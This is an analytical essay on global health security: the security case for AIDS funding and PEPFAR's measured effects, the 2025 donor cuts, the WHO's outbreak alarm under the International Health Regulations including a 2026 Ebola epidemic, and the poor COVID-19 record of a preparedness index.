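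Politicians choose public arguments to suit their audience, so a speech about mercy does not prove that mercy was the motive. Better evidence would come from the records of 2002, when a small White House group was quietly designing PEPFAR. If the group's memoranda were mainly about failing armies, or if the budget office raised its figure after a briefing on stability, the security argument would deserve much of the credit. If the memoranda were mainly about drug prices and how many patients clinics could take, it would deserve little. Feldbaum's interviews show that senior people repeated the argument, but not that it changed the budget.

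The 2005 figures give a rough upper limit on how much the security argument raised in a year. The Congressional Research Service estimated that donor governments provided about $4.3 billion of the $8.3 billion spent on AIDS that year, and the United States gave roughly half of their share. Even if the security argument had motivated every American dollar, it would account for about a quarter of the total. The true share must be smaller, unless American giving shamed other donors into following, as it may have done. It seems that the security argument helped make AIDS a subject for presidents and foreign ministers, and that other motives then determined how much they spent and on what.

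Feldbaum judges the security argument more favorably, concluding that clear benefits followed wherever policymakers treated AIDS as a direct threat to national security and gave it priority. Two of his cases, though, are Uganda and Thailand, where leaders feared for their own countries and acted at home. These cases are good evidence that a government will fight an epidemic it believes endangers its own state, but much weaker evidence about what makes a rich country pay for treatment abroad.

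### What the money achieved

The clearest result is the rise in the number of people on treatment. In 2001 about 240,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were taking antiretroviral drugs, which stop the virus from multiplying. The number rose to 1.3 million by 2005 and 16.4 million by 2016. According to UNAIDS's *Global AIDS Brief* (2026), 32.1 million people worldwide were on treatment at the end of 2025. Deaths from AIDS-related illnesses fell from about 1.3 million in 2010 to 570,000 in 2025, and new infections fell by 43 per cent. UNAIDS also estimates that programmes to stop mothers passing on the virus have prevented nearly 4.8 million infections in children since 2000.

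Those numbers don't show how much PEPFAR itself contributed. To find out, Eran Bendavid of Stanford University and his colleagues compared its focus countries with other African countries. In a 2009 study, Bendavid and Jay Bhattacharya followed both groups from the late 1990s, several years before PEPFAR began. Trends in AIDS deaths were similar in both groups at first, then became more favourable in the focus countries. Trends in the share of adults living with HIV did not diverge. This is weaker evidence against PEPFAR than it seems, because treatment keeps infected people alive and so holds the share up.

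The 2009 study took its figures for AIDS deaths from UNAIDS, whose models estimate deaths partly from the number of people on treatment. A programme that put more people on treatment would therefore lower the estimated deaths almost automatically. In 2012, Bendavid and colleagues avoided this problem by using household surveys in which adults reported whether their siblings were alive and, if not, when they had died. They counted deaths from all causes, so nobody had to decide which were due to AIDS. Adult mortality still fell more in the focus countries. Within Tanzania and Rwanda, it was also lower in the districts where PEPFAR worked most intensively.

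This is strong evidence by the standards of foreign aid, though the United States did not choose the focus countries at random. It may have preferred governments able to run a treatment programme, and those governments might have reduced deaths faster anyway. The comparison within countries partly addresses this problem because the districts shared a national government, but officials did not choose the districts at random either.

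The American government's official count of lives saved, which runs to tens of millions, comes from a model. Analysts estimate how many people would have died without the programmes and subtract the number they think did die. The result depends on who they assume would have paid for treatment without PEPFAR. If they assume nobody else would have, the programme gets credit for nearly every survivor. If they assume the Global Fund and African governments would have filled part of the gap, it gets less. Bendavid's comparison avoids some of this problem because the countries outside the focus group did have other donors, so his estimates are much smaller than the official count, though they also cover far fewer years.

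### How the money held up before 2025

The rapid growth lasted until the financial crisis. Donor governments paid out $7.6 billion in 2009, slightly less than the year before, which ended a run of large yearly increases (Positively Positive, *KFF/UNAIDS Finds Donor Nation Support For AIDS Relief Was Flat In 2009*). In 2010 they paid out 10 per cent less than in 2009. KFF attributed the fall to real reductions in aid, shifts in exchange rates and slower American payments that did not reflect a budget cut (Positively Positive, 2011).

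Wexler, Kates and Oum (2026) found in *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025* that donor governments other than the United States cut their combined funding from $3.2 billion in 2011 to $1.6 billion in 2025. Their direct aid to countries fell by 78 per cent. The United States, by contrast, had raised its payments to $6.7 billion by 2024, from about $4.6 billion in 2011, a figure calculated from its 59 per cent share of donor money that year.

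By then the security argument for AIDS had rarely been made for years, and concern about health security had moved to fast-moving outbreaks. *Reflections on 40 Years of AIDS* says that health security eclipsed health development in the epidemic's fourth decade, while donors largely kept up their commitments on AIDS. The money therefore outlasted the security argument that is supposed to have raised it. One reason is probably that patients must take the drugs for life. A donor who stops paying abandons particular people who will fall ill, which is much harder to defend than declining to fund treatment in the first place. The same article warned that it was "unrealistic" to expect the United States to pay indefinitely for most of the world's AIDS response.

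### The cuts of 2025

In January 2025, at the start of President Donald Trump's second term, the American government froze foreign aid and began reviewing whether the aid served the national interest. It cancelled many HIV projects, dissolved the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had run most American health programmes abroad, and moved what remained to the State Department. American payments for HIV stopped for a time and then resumed more slowly.

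Wexler and colleagues put those payments at $4.6 billion in 2025, down $2.1 billion, or almost a third, from the year before and roughly the level of 2011. Other donors' funding was flat, so the American cut accounted for the whole fall in total donor funding, from $8.3 billion to $6.2 billion. This was the largest drop since donors began to increase their funding for AIDS, and it left the total at its lowest level since 2007. The United States also stopped contributing to UNAIDS, whose income from donor governments fell by 65 per cent.

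Money from all sources fell much less. UNAIDS's *United to end AIDS* (2026) puts the 2025 total at $17.6 billion, down 6 per cent. International money fell by $1.6 billion, or 18 per cent, but the governments of affected countries offset part of this by raising their own spending by 4 per cent. (Wexler and colleagues apply the 18 per cent to the total, which seems to be a mistake.) More than 55 countries have since reported increases in their HIV budgets, but many can afford little more. Twenty-eight African countries spend more on servicing debt than on health.

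Congress did not vote for most of these cuts. The administration asked it to cancel about $400 million of HIV money for 2025 and to cut the HIV budget for 2026 by at least 40 per cent, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2024*. Congress instead kept HIV appropriations steady. A budget bill described in Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo* provided $5.8 billion for HIV programmes, including PEPFAR. But the administration did not spend all the money Congress had appropriated, and Wexler and colleagues could not say how much of the rest it would ever spend. PEPFAR's supporters had concentrated for two decades on winning votes in Congress, but in 2025 those votes no longer ensured that the money would be spent.

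The measured effects on services are uneven. Treatment held up best. The number of people on antiretroviral drugs rose by 2.7 per cent in 2025, against an average of about 4 per cent in earlier years, largely because governments moved quickly to protect it. Prevention did badly:

- The number of people receiving pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), drugs that protect people who do not have the virus, fell by 38 per cent across 62 countries.
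- In one donor's programme, HIV testing fell by 22 per cent in heavily affected countries, and funding for condom programmes fell by 93 per cent.
- Voluntary male circumcisions, which reduce men's risk of infection, fell by 53 per cent in the priority countries.
- Testing for advanced HIV disease fell by 35 per cent across six countries.

The last two figures come from allAfrica's *Decades of Gains Against Aids Could Unravel As HIV Funding Dries Up*, which also reports that PrEP use fell by 59 per cent among sex workers and 58 per cent among people who inject drugs, but 17 per cent among gay men and other men who have sex with men. Community organisations had often been the only ones reaching these groups. In one survey, more than 80 per cent of civil society organisations were working at less than half their capacity by the end of 2025.

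These are all year-on-year comparisons, without a group of countries that escaped the cuts. Still, the falls were so large and sudden that it is hard to think of another cause.

Nobody can yet say how many people have died because of the cuts; so far there are only projections. New infections and deaths kept falling in 2025, but UNAIDS's estimates do not capture the full effect, according to The Straits Times' *World HIV fight under pressure despite progress*. Infections show up in the data with a delay, and a person who stops treatment may take years to die. In 2025 UNAIDS projected six million additional infections if American funding did not return, according to RegTech Africa's *HIV Prevention Falters as Poorer Nations Struggle to Offset Donor Cuts* (2025). That projection assumed a permanent withdrawal, but the United States resumed part of its funding, so it overstates the likely effect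 of the actual cuts. In the foreword to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), Winnie Byanyima, the agency's director, writes that meeting the targets governments adopted in June 2026 could avert 1.3 million deaths and 3.2 million infections by 2030. This projection depends on money that governments have not yet provided.

Some countries are far more exposed to aid cuts than others. Foreign money pays for up to 98 per cent of the HIV response in Nigeria, 94 per cent in Mozambique and 80 per cent in Uganda. Zambia had been receiving about $600 million a year in American aid, including $367 million for HIV, according to IBTimes Australia's *World AIDS Day 2026* (2026). The head of Zambia's National AIDS Council said the country had already met the UN targets for diagnosis, treatment and suppression of the virus when the funding stopped.

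### Whether self-interest protects aid

Elbe expected aid given out of self-interest to last only as long as the danger did. The opposite argument is that such aid should last longer, because voters tire of charity but keep caring about their own safety. Some evidence from the AIDS record supports each view.

The case for appealing to donors' self-interest rests on the years between 2011 and 2024, when the United States, the only donor that had formally called AIDS a security threat, increased its funding and the other donors halved theirs. But this compares one country with the rest, and the United States also had PEPFAR, with its own staff, supporters in both parties and millions of patients. Any of these could have sustained the funding without the security argument.

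The cuts of 2025 do not clearly support either side. They fit Elbe's argument in that the predicted collapse of African states had never come and the money was cut. But the administration cut almost all foreign aid, including programmes that nobody had justified on security grounds, and Wexler and colleagues note that American payments for HIV fell less steeply than American development aid as a whole. An estimate from mid-2025, reported in Think Global Health's *State of Global Health Funding* (2025), put the fall in American health aid at 67 per cent, about twice the fall in HIV payments, although it covers planned cuts and so is not strictly comparable.

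The distribution of cuts within HIV programmes is better evidence of motive than the totals are. Donors and governments protected people who were already on treatment, whereas a donor that feared the virus as a danger to itself would have protected prevention first, to stop the virus from spreading. The two aims overlap, since patients whose treatment works do not pass the virus to sexual partners. But a programme run mainly for containment would not have let PrEP use among sex workers fall by more than half while it kept supplying existing patients. The obligation to patients seems to have protected funding better than the threat of the virus did.

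An aid programme defended as serving the donor's interest also has to be justified again whenever a new government defines that interest differently. In 2025, for example, American officials reviewed aid programmes to see whether they matched the national interest, as KFF describes. Such a programme must also compete with everything else meant to make the country safer, and it will usually lose to military spending. When Britain and Germany made large cuts to aid in 2025, they moved the money to defence, according to Newswav's *Countries slash global health aid for poorer countries* (2025).

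Aid based on self-interest continued, but it became smaller and more conditional. Under the America First Global Health Strategy of September 2025, the United States continues to support countries that agree to pay a growing share themselves, and by April 2026 it had signed agreements covering HIV with 28 of them. Wexler and colleagues estimate that the strategy would reduce American funding to countries by $7.3 billion over five years compared with the previous five. Even after the cuts, the United States provides 74 per cent of donor governments' money for HIV, a larger share than in 2011. Other donors show no sign of replacing the money it has cut. The OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) projects that aid for health will fall again in 2026, with reproductive health, the category that includes HIV, among the worst affected.

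## The international alarm for outbreaks, and whom it protects

While donors were building up their AIDS programmes, an outbreak in China led governments to rewrite the rules on reporting disease. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new lung infection that killed about one patient in ten, appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. Local officials concealed the outbreak, and China did not report it to the WHO until February 2003. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong spent a night at a hotel in Hong Kong, where other guests caught the virus and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. About 8,000 people had caught SARS by the time health workers stopped it in July.

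China's silence broke no international rule, because the IHR then in force dated from 1969 and by 2003 required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The WHO had no formal right to act on information from other sources, but its staff did so anyway. They had picked up rumours from Guangdong by email and from automated searches of the news. In the spring of 2003 they issued a global alert and advised travellers to stay away from Hong Kong, Guangdong and, for a few days, Toronto. The advice about Toronto infuriated Canada, but most governments concluded afterwards that the WHO needed such powers. Governments had been discussing a revision of the rules since 1995, and after SARS they finished it in two years. The new Regulations came into force in June 2007.

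Wenham calls the resulting system one of the best examples of international cooperation on any issue, and thinks it would arguably not exist if governments had not come to see disease as a security matter. The history of 2003 only partly supports this second claim. SARS shut hospitals in Toronto and emptied hotels and airports across East Asia that year, and governments might have wanted better reporting as a result even if nobody had called disease a security matter.

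### How the alarm works

The 2005 rules cover any event that could endanger people in other countries, including a new infection, a chemical spill or a leak of radioactive material. Every country must keep an office, the National IHR Focal Point, that the WHO can reach at any hour.

When health officials learn of a worrying event, they work through a flow chart, WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*. They must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or influenza of a subtype new to humans. For anything else they answer four questions:

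- Does the event do serious harm to public health?
- Is it out of the ordinary for that place or time?
- Could it well spread to other countries?
- Are other governments likely to restrict travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO. Officials must always ask the questions about certain diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. The answer to the question about travel and trade depends on how other governments are likely to react as well as on the disease. Fear of that reaction is also the main reason a government might prefer not to report an outbreak.

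The country has 24 hours to notify after officials finish their assessment. In proposed amendments that WHO (2023) compiled, Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand all proposed a 48-hour limit on the assessment.

The biggest change since SARS is that when a country does not report an outbreak, the WHO may now use information from doctors, journalists, laboratories and charities. It must first ask the government to verify the information, and the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO may tell other countries what it knows. Governments can still conceal outbreaks, but they now risk the WHO disclosing them.

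Most notifications never lead to an emergency declaration. The Director-General declares a PHEIC when an event is extraordinary, endangers other countries through the spread of disease, and may need a coordinated international response. He consults the affected government, which cannot veto the decision. For each event, he also picks an Emergency Committee from a standing list of experts, including at least one nominated by the affected country. The committee only advises him, and until 2011 the WHO did not publish its members' names.

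After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he renews them. Governments do not have to follow them. A country that restricts travel more than the WHO advises must explain why, but faces no penalty. A declaration does not automatically release money either. In securitization theory's terms, the Director-General can make the securitizing move alone, but exceptional measures follow only if governments, his audience, accept it.

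### Ebola in 2026, question by question

In mid-May 2026, laboratories confirmed Ebola in Ituri, a north-eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where armed groups have fought for decades. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola that Congo had recorded only once before, in 2012. WHO's statement of 17 May, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic* (2026), contains enough facts to answer all four questions.

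The impact was serious, with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths reported by Congo, and at least four health workers dead of what looked like a haemorrhagic fever. The event was also unusual because people were dying in clusters in several districts and there was no approved vaccine or treatment for this species of virus. Two yes answers are enough to require a country to notify the WHO.

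The risk of international spread was clear, because two travellers from Congo had tested positive in Uganda's capital, Kampala, within 24 hours of each other, with no apparent link between them. Travel restrictions were likely too, since many governments had imposed them during earlier Ebola outbreaks. The WHO urged countries not to close their borders, because closures push travellers to informal crossings that nobody monitors.

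The flow chart is only useful once someone has noticed the patients and tested them. Its questions would have been much harder to answer a few weeks earlier, because a handful of unexplained deaths in a region where malaria and other fevers are common would not have looked especially serious or unusual. Eight of the first 13 samples tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was already much larger than the official count. In August Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's Director-General, said that the epidemic "had a big head start", according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026).

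Tedros declared a PHEIC on 17 May, within days of the laboratory results. In remarks published by WHO (2026), he said he was the first Director-General to declare one before convening an Emergency Committee. He could do so because he had consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda. The committee met two days later and agreed.

### What the WHO has declared

By late November 2026 the WHO had declared nine emergencies:

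| Disease | Declared | Ended | Main places affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | August 2010 | Mexico and the United States, then worldwide |
| Polio | May 2014 | Continuing | Pakistan, Afghanistan and several other countries |
| Ebola | August 2014 | March 2016 | Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone |
| Zika and associated birth defects | February 2016 | November 2016 | Brazil and other countries in the Americas |
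| Ebola | July 2019 | June 2020 | Eastern Congo |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2023 | Worldwide |
| Mpox | July 2022 | May 2023 | Europe and the Americas, then worldwide |
| Mpox, a different strain | August 2024 | September 2025 | Congo and its neighbours |
| Ebola, Bundibugyo species | May 2026 | Continuing | Congo, with a smaller outbreak in Uganda |

Several events that might have qualified were never declared international emergencies. An Emergency Committee met ten times between 2013 and 2015 about MERS, a coronavirus that spread mainly in Saudi Arabia and South Korea, and never advised a declaration. Another committee considered yellow fever in Angola in 2016 and decided against a declaration. The WHO did not convene a committee for the cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in 2010 and killed almost 10,000 people, or for the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011.

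The clearest case of a late declaration before COVID-19 was Ebola in eastern Congo in 2019. The committee met in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and each time advised against declaring an emergency. In April it said that a declaration would bring "no added benefit", a test the Regulations do not contain. In June, with more than 1,400 people dead and cases confirmed in Uganda, members worried that other governments would respond with restrictions that would damage Congo's economy. Tedros declared the emergency in July, after a case reached Goma, a large city with an international airport. Wenham writes that the outbreak had met the legal criteria long before the committee's fourth meeting that month.

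Mpox raised a different complaint, because the disease had circulated in central and west Africa for decades without causing much alarm abroad, and the WHO declared an emergency in July 2022, once it was spreading in Europe and the Americas. Even then, most of the committee opposed the declaration, and Tedros overruled them.

### The 2024 amendments

Critics had long complained that the alarm was either on or off, and some proposed an intermediate warning. In June 2024 the World Health Assembly instead amended the Regulations to add a higher level. A "pandemic emergency" is a PHEIC caused by an infectious disease that is spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems and disrupting their societies or economies, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid and fair international action involving the whole of government. The amendments also made equity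 and solidarity principles of the Regulations and asked the WHO to help countries obtain medical products. They set up a committee of governments to oversee the rules, and a mechanism to help poorer countries find money.

WHO sent governments the text on 19 September 2024 (WHO, 2024). It became binding one year after that notice on governments that had not objected within ten months, and those that needed longer to change their laws could say so.

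The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that the wording was vague and would let the WHO interfere with American sovereignty. Italy also rejected them, and Israel's health minister announced that his country would too. The wording on solidarity is vague, but the fear about sovereignty is hard to reconcile with the rules, because the Director-General's recommendations are still only advice and he cannot order a lockdown or a vaccination campaign. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

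When Tedros declared the emergency in May 2026, he also had to decide whether it was a pandemic emergency, and he concluded that it was not. No Director-General has yet used this new category.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa tested the 2005 system harder than any earlier event, and much of the argument about whom the system serves goes back to it. The first known patient, a small child in a village in southern Guinea, died in December 2013. Doctors did not identify the disease until March 2014, when it was already crossing into Liberia. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that treated many of the patients, said in June that the epidemic was out of control. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency on 8 August, after governments had reported more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths.

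The WHO declared the Ebola outbreak an emergency about two weeks after two American aid workers fell ill in Liberia, and within days of their evacuation to a hospital in Atlanta. Many people concluded that the WHO had acted only once white foreigners were sick. A 2018 review of H1N1, Ebola and Zika by Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg also found that direct effects on the United States seemed to speed up emergency declarations.

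The timing fits that reading, but it also fits another. On 20 July a man infected in Liberia flew to Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, and started a new outbreak there. This was the first time in the epidemic that the virus had reached a new country by air, which mattered because the legal test depends on international spread. Both events happened in the same fortnight, so the dates alone cannot show which reading is right.

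Internal WHO documents that the Associated Press published in 2015 suggest another cause of delay. They show officials discussing a declaration in early June 2014 but holding back because they feared it would anger the governments of the affected countries and hurt their economies. If those fears delayed the declaration, part of the delay came from deference to poor countries' governments, and it harmed the people of those countries.

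The response went beyond the Regulations on 18 September 2014, when the Security Council adopted Resolution 2177 and determined that the extent of the Ebola outbreak "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". The Council had never said this about a disease. In 2000 its members had agreed to say only, in a preamble, that AIDS "may pose a risk" if unchecked. More than 130 states co-sponsored the Ebola resolution, a record at the time, and the United States held the Council's presidency, as it had in 2000. Unlike in 2000, the affected states wanted the Council involved, and the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had already written to the Secretary-General asking for help.

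The Council's resolution called on governments to lift general travel bans and keep their borders open, and on airlines to keep flying, but it did not compel them to do so. Australia, a Council member that voted for the resolution, stopped processing visas for people from the affected countries the following month. Canada did much the same a few days later. The resolution fully succeeded with its audience as a securitizing move, but two of the governments that had accepted the claim then did what the resolution had asked them not to do.

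Money and soldiers arrived faster. China, Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States all sent military personnel. According to Wenham, they built treatment centres, trained health workers, treated foreign staff and some local patients, and helped to organise contact tracing and quarantine. She regards this as a new stage, because armies had until then mostly dealt with disease at home, at their own governments' discretion. The deployments were not imposed, since Liberia's president had asked President Obama for help, and MSF, which normally keeps its distance from armies, had called for military teams trained in biological disasters.

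The troops' contribution is less clear. According to Wenham, people broadly saw them as pivotal in ending the epidemic. But new cases in Liberia began to fall in the autumn, before the first American-built treatment units opened, and *The New York Times* reported in 2015 that the 11 units had treated only 28 Ebola patients. Changes in how Liberians cared for the sick and buried the dead probably mattered more. The case that British soldiers helped end the epidemic is stronger in Sierra Leone, where it peaked later. Soldiers also brought laboratories, transport and some confidence that the outside world had not given up, which case counts do not measure.

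The timing of the US response is also evidence against the simplest version of the charge of self-interest. Obama announced the deployment two weeks before a Dallas hospital diagnosed the first case in the United States. Congress approved the large sum, $5.4 billion, only after that diagnosis, in December.

After 2014, governments used soldiers more readily. Brazil deployed 60 per cent of its armed forces against the mosquitoes that carry Zika, as a first option and under the slogan of a war on the mosquito. International guidelines say foreign armies should help in disasters only when no comparable civilian alternative exists, but Wenham doubts that officials still treat them as a last resort. She also points to the danger for health workers. In eastern Congo in 2018 and 2019, soldiers and police escorted Ebola teams in an area where several armed groups were fighting, and attackers burned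 treatment centres and killed staff. The escorts may have made the teams look like a party to the conflict, but the teams needed escorts because people were already attacking them, so it is hard to tell how much harm the escorts did.

### What a faster alarm achieved in 2026

In 2026 the WHO did most of what its critics had wanted in 2014. It raised the alarm within days, and it did not wait for an infected American. The epidemic still became the second largest Ebola outbreak on record. The counts below are for confirmed cases in Congo, and officials still revise them:

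| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths | Provinces affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August | 5,021 | 2,378 | 6 |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 | 7 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 8 |
| 29 November | 12,366 | 6,082 | 8 |

On 18 November Tedros decided, on the committee's advice, that the emergency should continue, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Of the 720 people who had died in the previous three weeks, 452 died outside treatment centres, where they could easily infect relatives. Only 15 per cent of new cases were among known contacts of patients, according to The Straits Times' *Congo’s Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*. A Reuters analysis of satellite images, described in the same article, found that the official death toll may be far too low in two of the worst-hit areas.

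War is the most obvious reason. In November fighting trapped WHO staff in a hospital's maternity ward for more than 24 hours, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026). Another reason is the lack of an approved vaccine for the species behind this outbreak. The licensed vaccine protects against the Zaire species, which caused the epidemics of 2014 and 2018. Vaccination of patients' contacts with an experimental product began only on 30 November, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026).

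The people running the response are responsible for some of the failure. Jean Kaseya, head of the African Union's public health agency, called coordination between Congo and its donors "a collective failure", according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026). MSF thought the response in North Kivu was too slow and said that organisations had overlooked another province, Haut-Uélé. The WHO and the African agency now want $1.576 billion for six months. The United States paid for much of the 2014 response but has since closed its aid agency and left the WHO. This has probably made a difference, though nobody has measured how much.

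Uganda is an example of how the same alarm can work in a country at peace. It confirmed 20 cases and two deaths, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) reports no new cases there after 16 July. But Uganda also had fewer infections to trace at the start, and its doctors have dealt with Ebola several times, so the comparison makes the alarm look somewhat more effective than it is.

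### Does the system guard rich states from poor ones?

In *Global health security: security for whom? Security from what?* (2011), Simon Rushton argued that the global health security system in practice mostly protects Western states, though officials describe it as something every country shares. It concentrates on diseases that could spread to those states, and on containing outbreaks more than preventing them. Poor countries have to build the surveillance, while the diseases that kill most of their own people get much less attention.

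The idea that Europe needs protection from diseases elsewhere is old. *Health security* traces the International Health Regulations (IHR) back to the International Sanitary Conferences that France began in 1851, where European governments tried to standardise quarantine against "exotic" diseases. The 2005 version requires every country to maintain "core capacities" such as laboratories, surveillance and border inspection. *Accountability of Member States for Achieving the IHR Core Capacities*, which takes a campaigning stance, describes how criticism of countries that lacked these capacities, most of them poor, turned into outside inspections after 2014. The inspections scored national preparedness, and COVID-19 soon tested those scores.

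McCoy, Roberts and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature in *Global health security and the health-security nexus* and contrasted two approaches. What they call neo-colonial health security sees disease as a danger to security, puts the safety of the wealthy and healthy first, and treats poor countries as the source of the threat. It favours surveillance and new biomedical technology. Universal health security starts from people who already live in insecure conditions and sees disease more often as a result of insecurity. It counts poverty, hunger, human rights abuses and lack of health care as threats to health.

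McCoy and colleagues illustrate the neo-colonial approach with a UN panel's warning of affluent states "held hostage to the ability of the poorest State" to contain a new disease. The contrast between the two approaches is useful, but both are ideals that few real programmes fit neatly. A laboratory in Ituri that can identify Ebola helps protect nurses nearby as well as travellers in Brussels. *The ‘Other’ face of health security* argues, more harshly, that the system protects some populations and merely watches and contains others, and calls talk of health security "for all" beyond paradoxical.

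If the charge were right about the alarm itself, the WHO would declare emergencies only when rich countries are in danger. The declarations for H1N1 in 2009, Zika in 2016 and mpox in 2022 fit this pattern, and Ebola in 2014 may. But the declarations for Ebola in 2019 and 2026 and for mpox in 2024 were for diseases that posed little danger outside Africa. ECDC's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), from the European Union's disease agency, rated the likelihood of infection for people in Europe "very low" at the time of the declaration. MERS also counts against the charge, because it struck two rich countries and the WHO never declared an emergency. Nine declarations are too few to settle the matter, but the WHO's timing does not look consistently biased.

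The evidence of bias is stronger in how governments and companies have prepared for outbreaks. Scientists identified Bundibugyo virus in 2007, and 19 years later there was still no approved vaccine. It was reasonable to start with the Zaire species, which had killed far more people. But the Zaire vaccine also reached patients only after the 2014 epidemic had frightened rich countries, although researchers had tested a version in monkeys about a decade earlier. The choice of diseases is skewed too, because an emergency must by definition be an extraordinary event, so malaria's normal yearly death toll cannot set off the alarm, however high it is.

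Defenders of the system can argue that if an earlier alarm saves lives, it first saves people living where the outbreak occurs, whatever the motives of the governments that pay. Almost all of the more than 11,000 people who died of Ebola between 2014 and 2016 lived in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and almost all of those who died of it in 2026 were Congolese. Nigeria stopped the outbreak in Lagos in 2014 after about 20 cases. Wenham, who criticizes much of the system, thinks it has proved able to reduce the spread of dangerous pathogens. She adds that the campaign against Zika's mosquitoes also reduced dengue, chikungunya and yellow fever, which the same mosquitoes carry and which had never attracted comparable attention.

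This is a good reply to the claim that poor countries gain nothing, but it doesn't answer the complaint about how the burden is divided. A government that reports an outbreak promptly can expect to lose trade and tourists, and the Regulations offer it no compensation. In May 2026 the WHO advised Congo and Uganda to screen every departing traveller and to keep contacts from going abroad for 21 days, and told distant countries that they did not need to screen arrivals. That is sensible epidemiology, since checking people at a few exits takes fewer resources than checking them at every airport in the world, but it leaves the work to the poorer countries. The arrangement is fair only if richer countries then keep trade open and send help, including vaccines, which they hoarded during COVID-19. Australia's visa ban in 2014 and the plan for Congo, for which the WHO was still seeking $1.576 billion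 six months into the epidemic, suggest that they often fail to do so.

### When everything becomes a security threat

The alarm could also fail if the security label spreads too far. Advocates for other causes borrow the label because it attracts money and the attention of ministers, though Wenham thinks no audience has yet accepted their claims. She worries that officials who hear that everything is a threat may tire of the claim and refuse emergency measures when a catastrophic outbreak comes. She quotes the health policy scholar Gavin Yamey's joke that toenail fungus will be next.

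She herself raises the objection that the label was always this wide. In its 2007 World Health Report, the WHO already counted economic instability, environmental change and weak health systems among the risks to health security. On that view, advocates are only now using the term as originally intended, which makes the charge of misuse less fair but leaves the risk of fatigue the same. According to Think Global Health, the political scientist Daniel Drezner similarly argues that officials have stretched the concept of American national security until it is "increasingly meaningless", and his examples include AIDS and pandemics.

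There is little evidence that audiences have tired. Wenham points to the Ebola outbreak in Congo that began in 2018, which took four committee meetings to be declared an emergency and got far less coverage than the West African outbreak had. She concedes that the two outbreaks differed greatly in scale and setting. The 2026 epidemic is not a clearer test. The WHO declared it an emergency almost at once and funding still fell short, but donors were cutting all kinds of health aid that year.

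She wants to keep the term, which she credits with raising $1.1 billion in American emergency money for Zika as well as the larger sum for Ebola. She proposes a scale on which officials would reserve "global health emergency" for the very largest events and use "crisis", "threat" and "concern" for lesser ones. They might then call in soldiers only at the top of the scale and leave routine work such as preparedness to civilians. She admits the main drawback, that diseases lower on the scale might not get the attention they need.

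The 2024 amendments added a level of alarm above the ordinary PHEIC, similar to the top of her scale, though for different reasons. Congo's epidemic correctly ranks below that level under the definition, because the virus has not spread widely in several countries. It is not yet clear whether donors will now treat an ordinary PHEIC as less serious.

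## What health security delivered during COVID-19

COVID-19 tested the alarm system and the preparations that governments had made in the name of health security. The WHO raised the alarm fairly early. When Tedros declared a PHEIC on 30 January 2020, the WHO knew of fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China, none of them fatal. Most governments then did little for weeks, and the independent panel that later reviewed the response for the WHO called February 2020 a lost month.

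### What the preparedness ranking predicted

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, and Johns Hopkins University published the first Global Health Security Index. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It also covers their health systems, compliance with international norms and "risk environment", meaning the political, social and economic conditions that make outbreaks worse. The United States came first and Britain second. In February 2020 President Trump held up a chart of the ranking at a White House briefing as evidence that the country was ready.

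The next table shows some of the 2019 ranks alongside deaths about two years into the pandemic. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected based on earlier years.

| Country | Rank in 2019 | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million | Estimated excess deaths per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2,536 | 3,010 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 2,172 | 2,210 |
| Australia | 4 | 86 | 10 |
| Canada | 5 | 793 | 680 |
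| Germany | 14 | 1,339 | 1,350 |
| Brazil | 22 | 2,882 | 3,150 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 10 | −500 |

The index did poorly in the first statistical tests. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared deaths up to 1 July 2020 with the index and with the scores from the WHO's inspections. The correlations were weak, at 0.31 and 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. Countries with higher scores also tended to report more deaths, not fewer. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published studies that tested the index concluded that it had failed.

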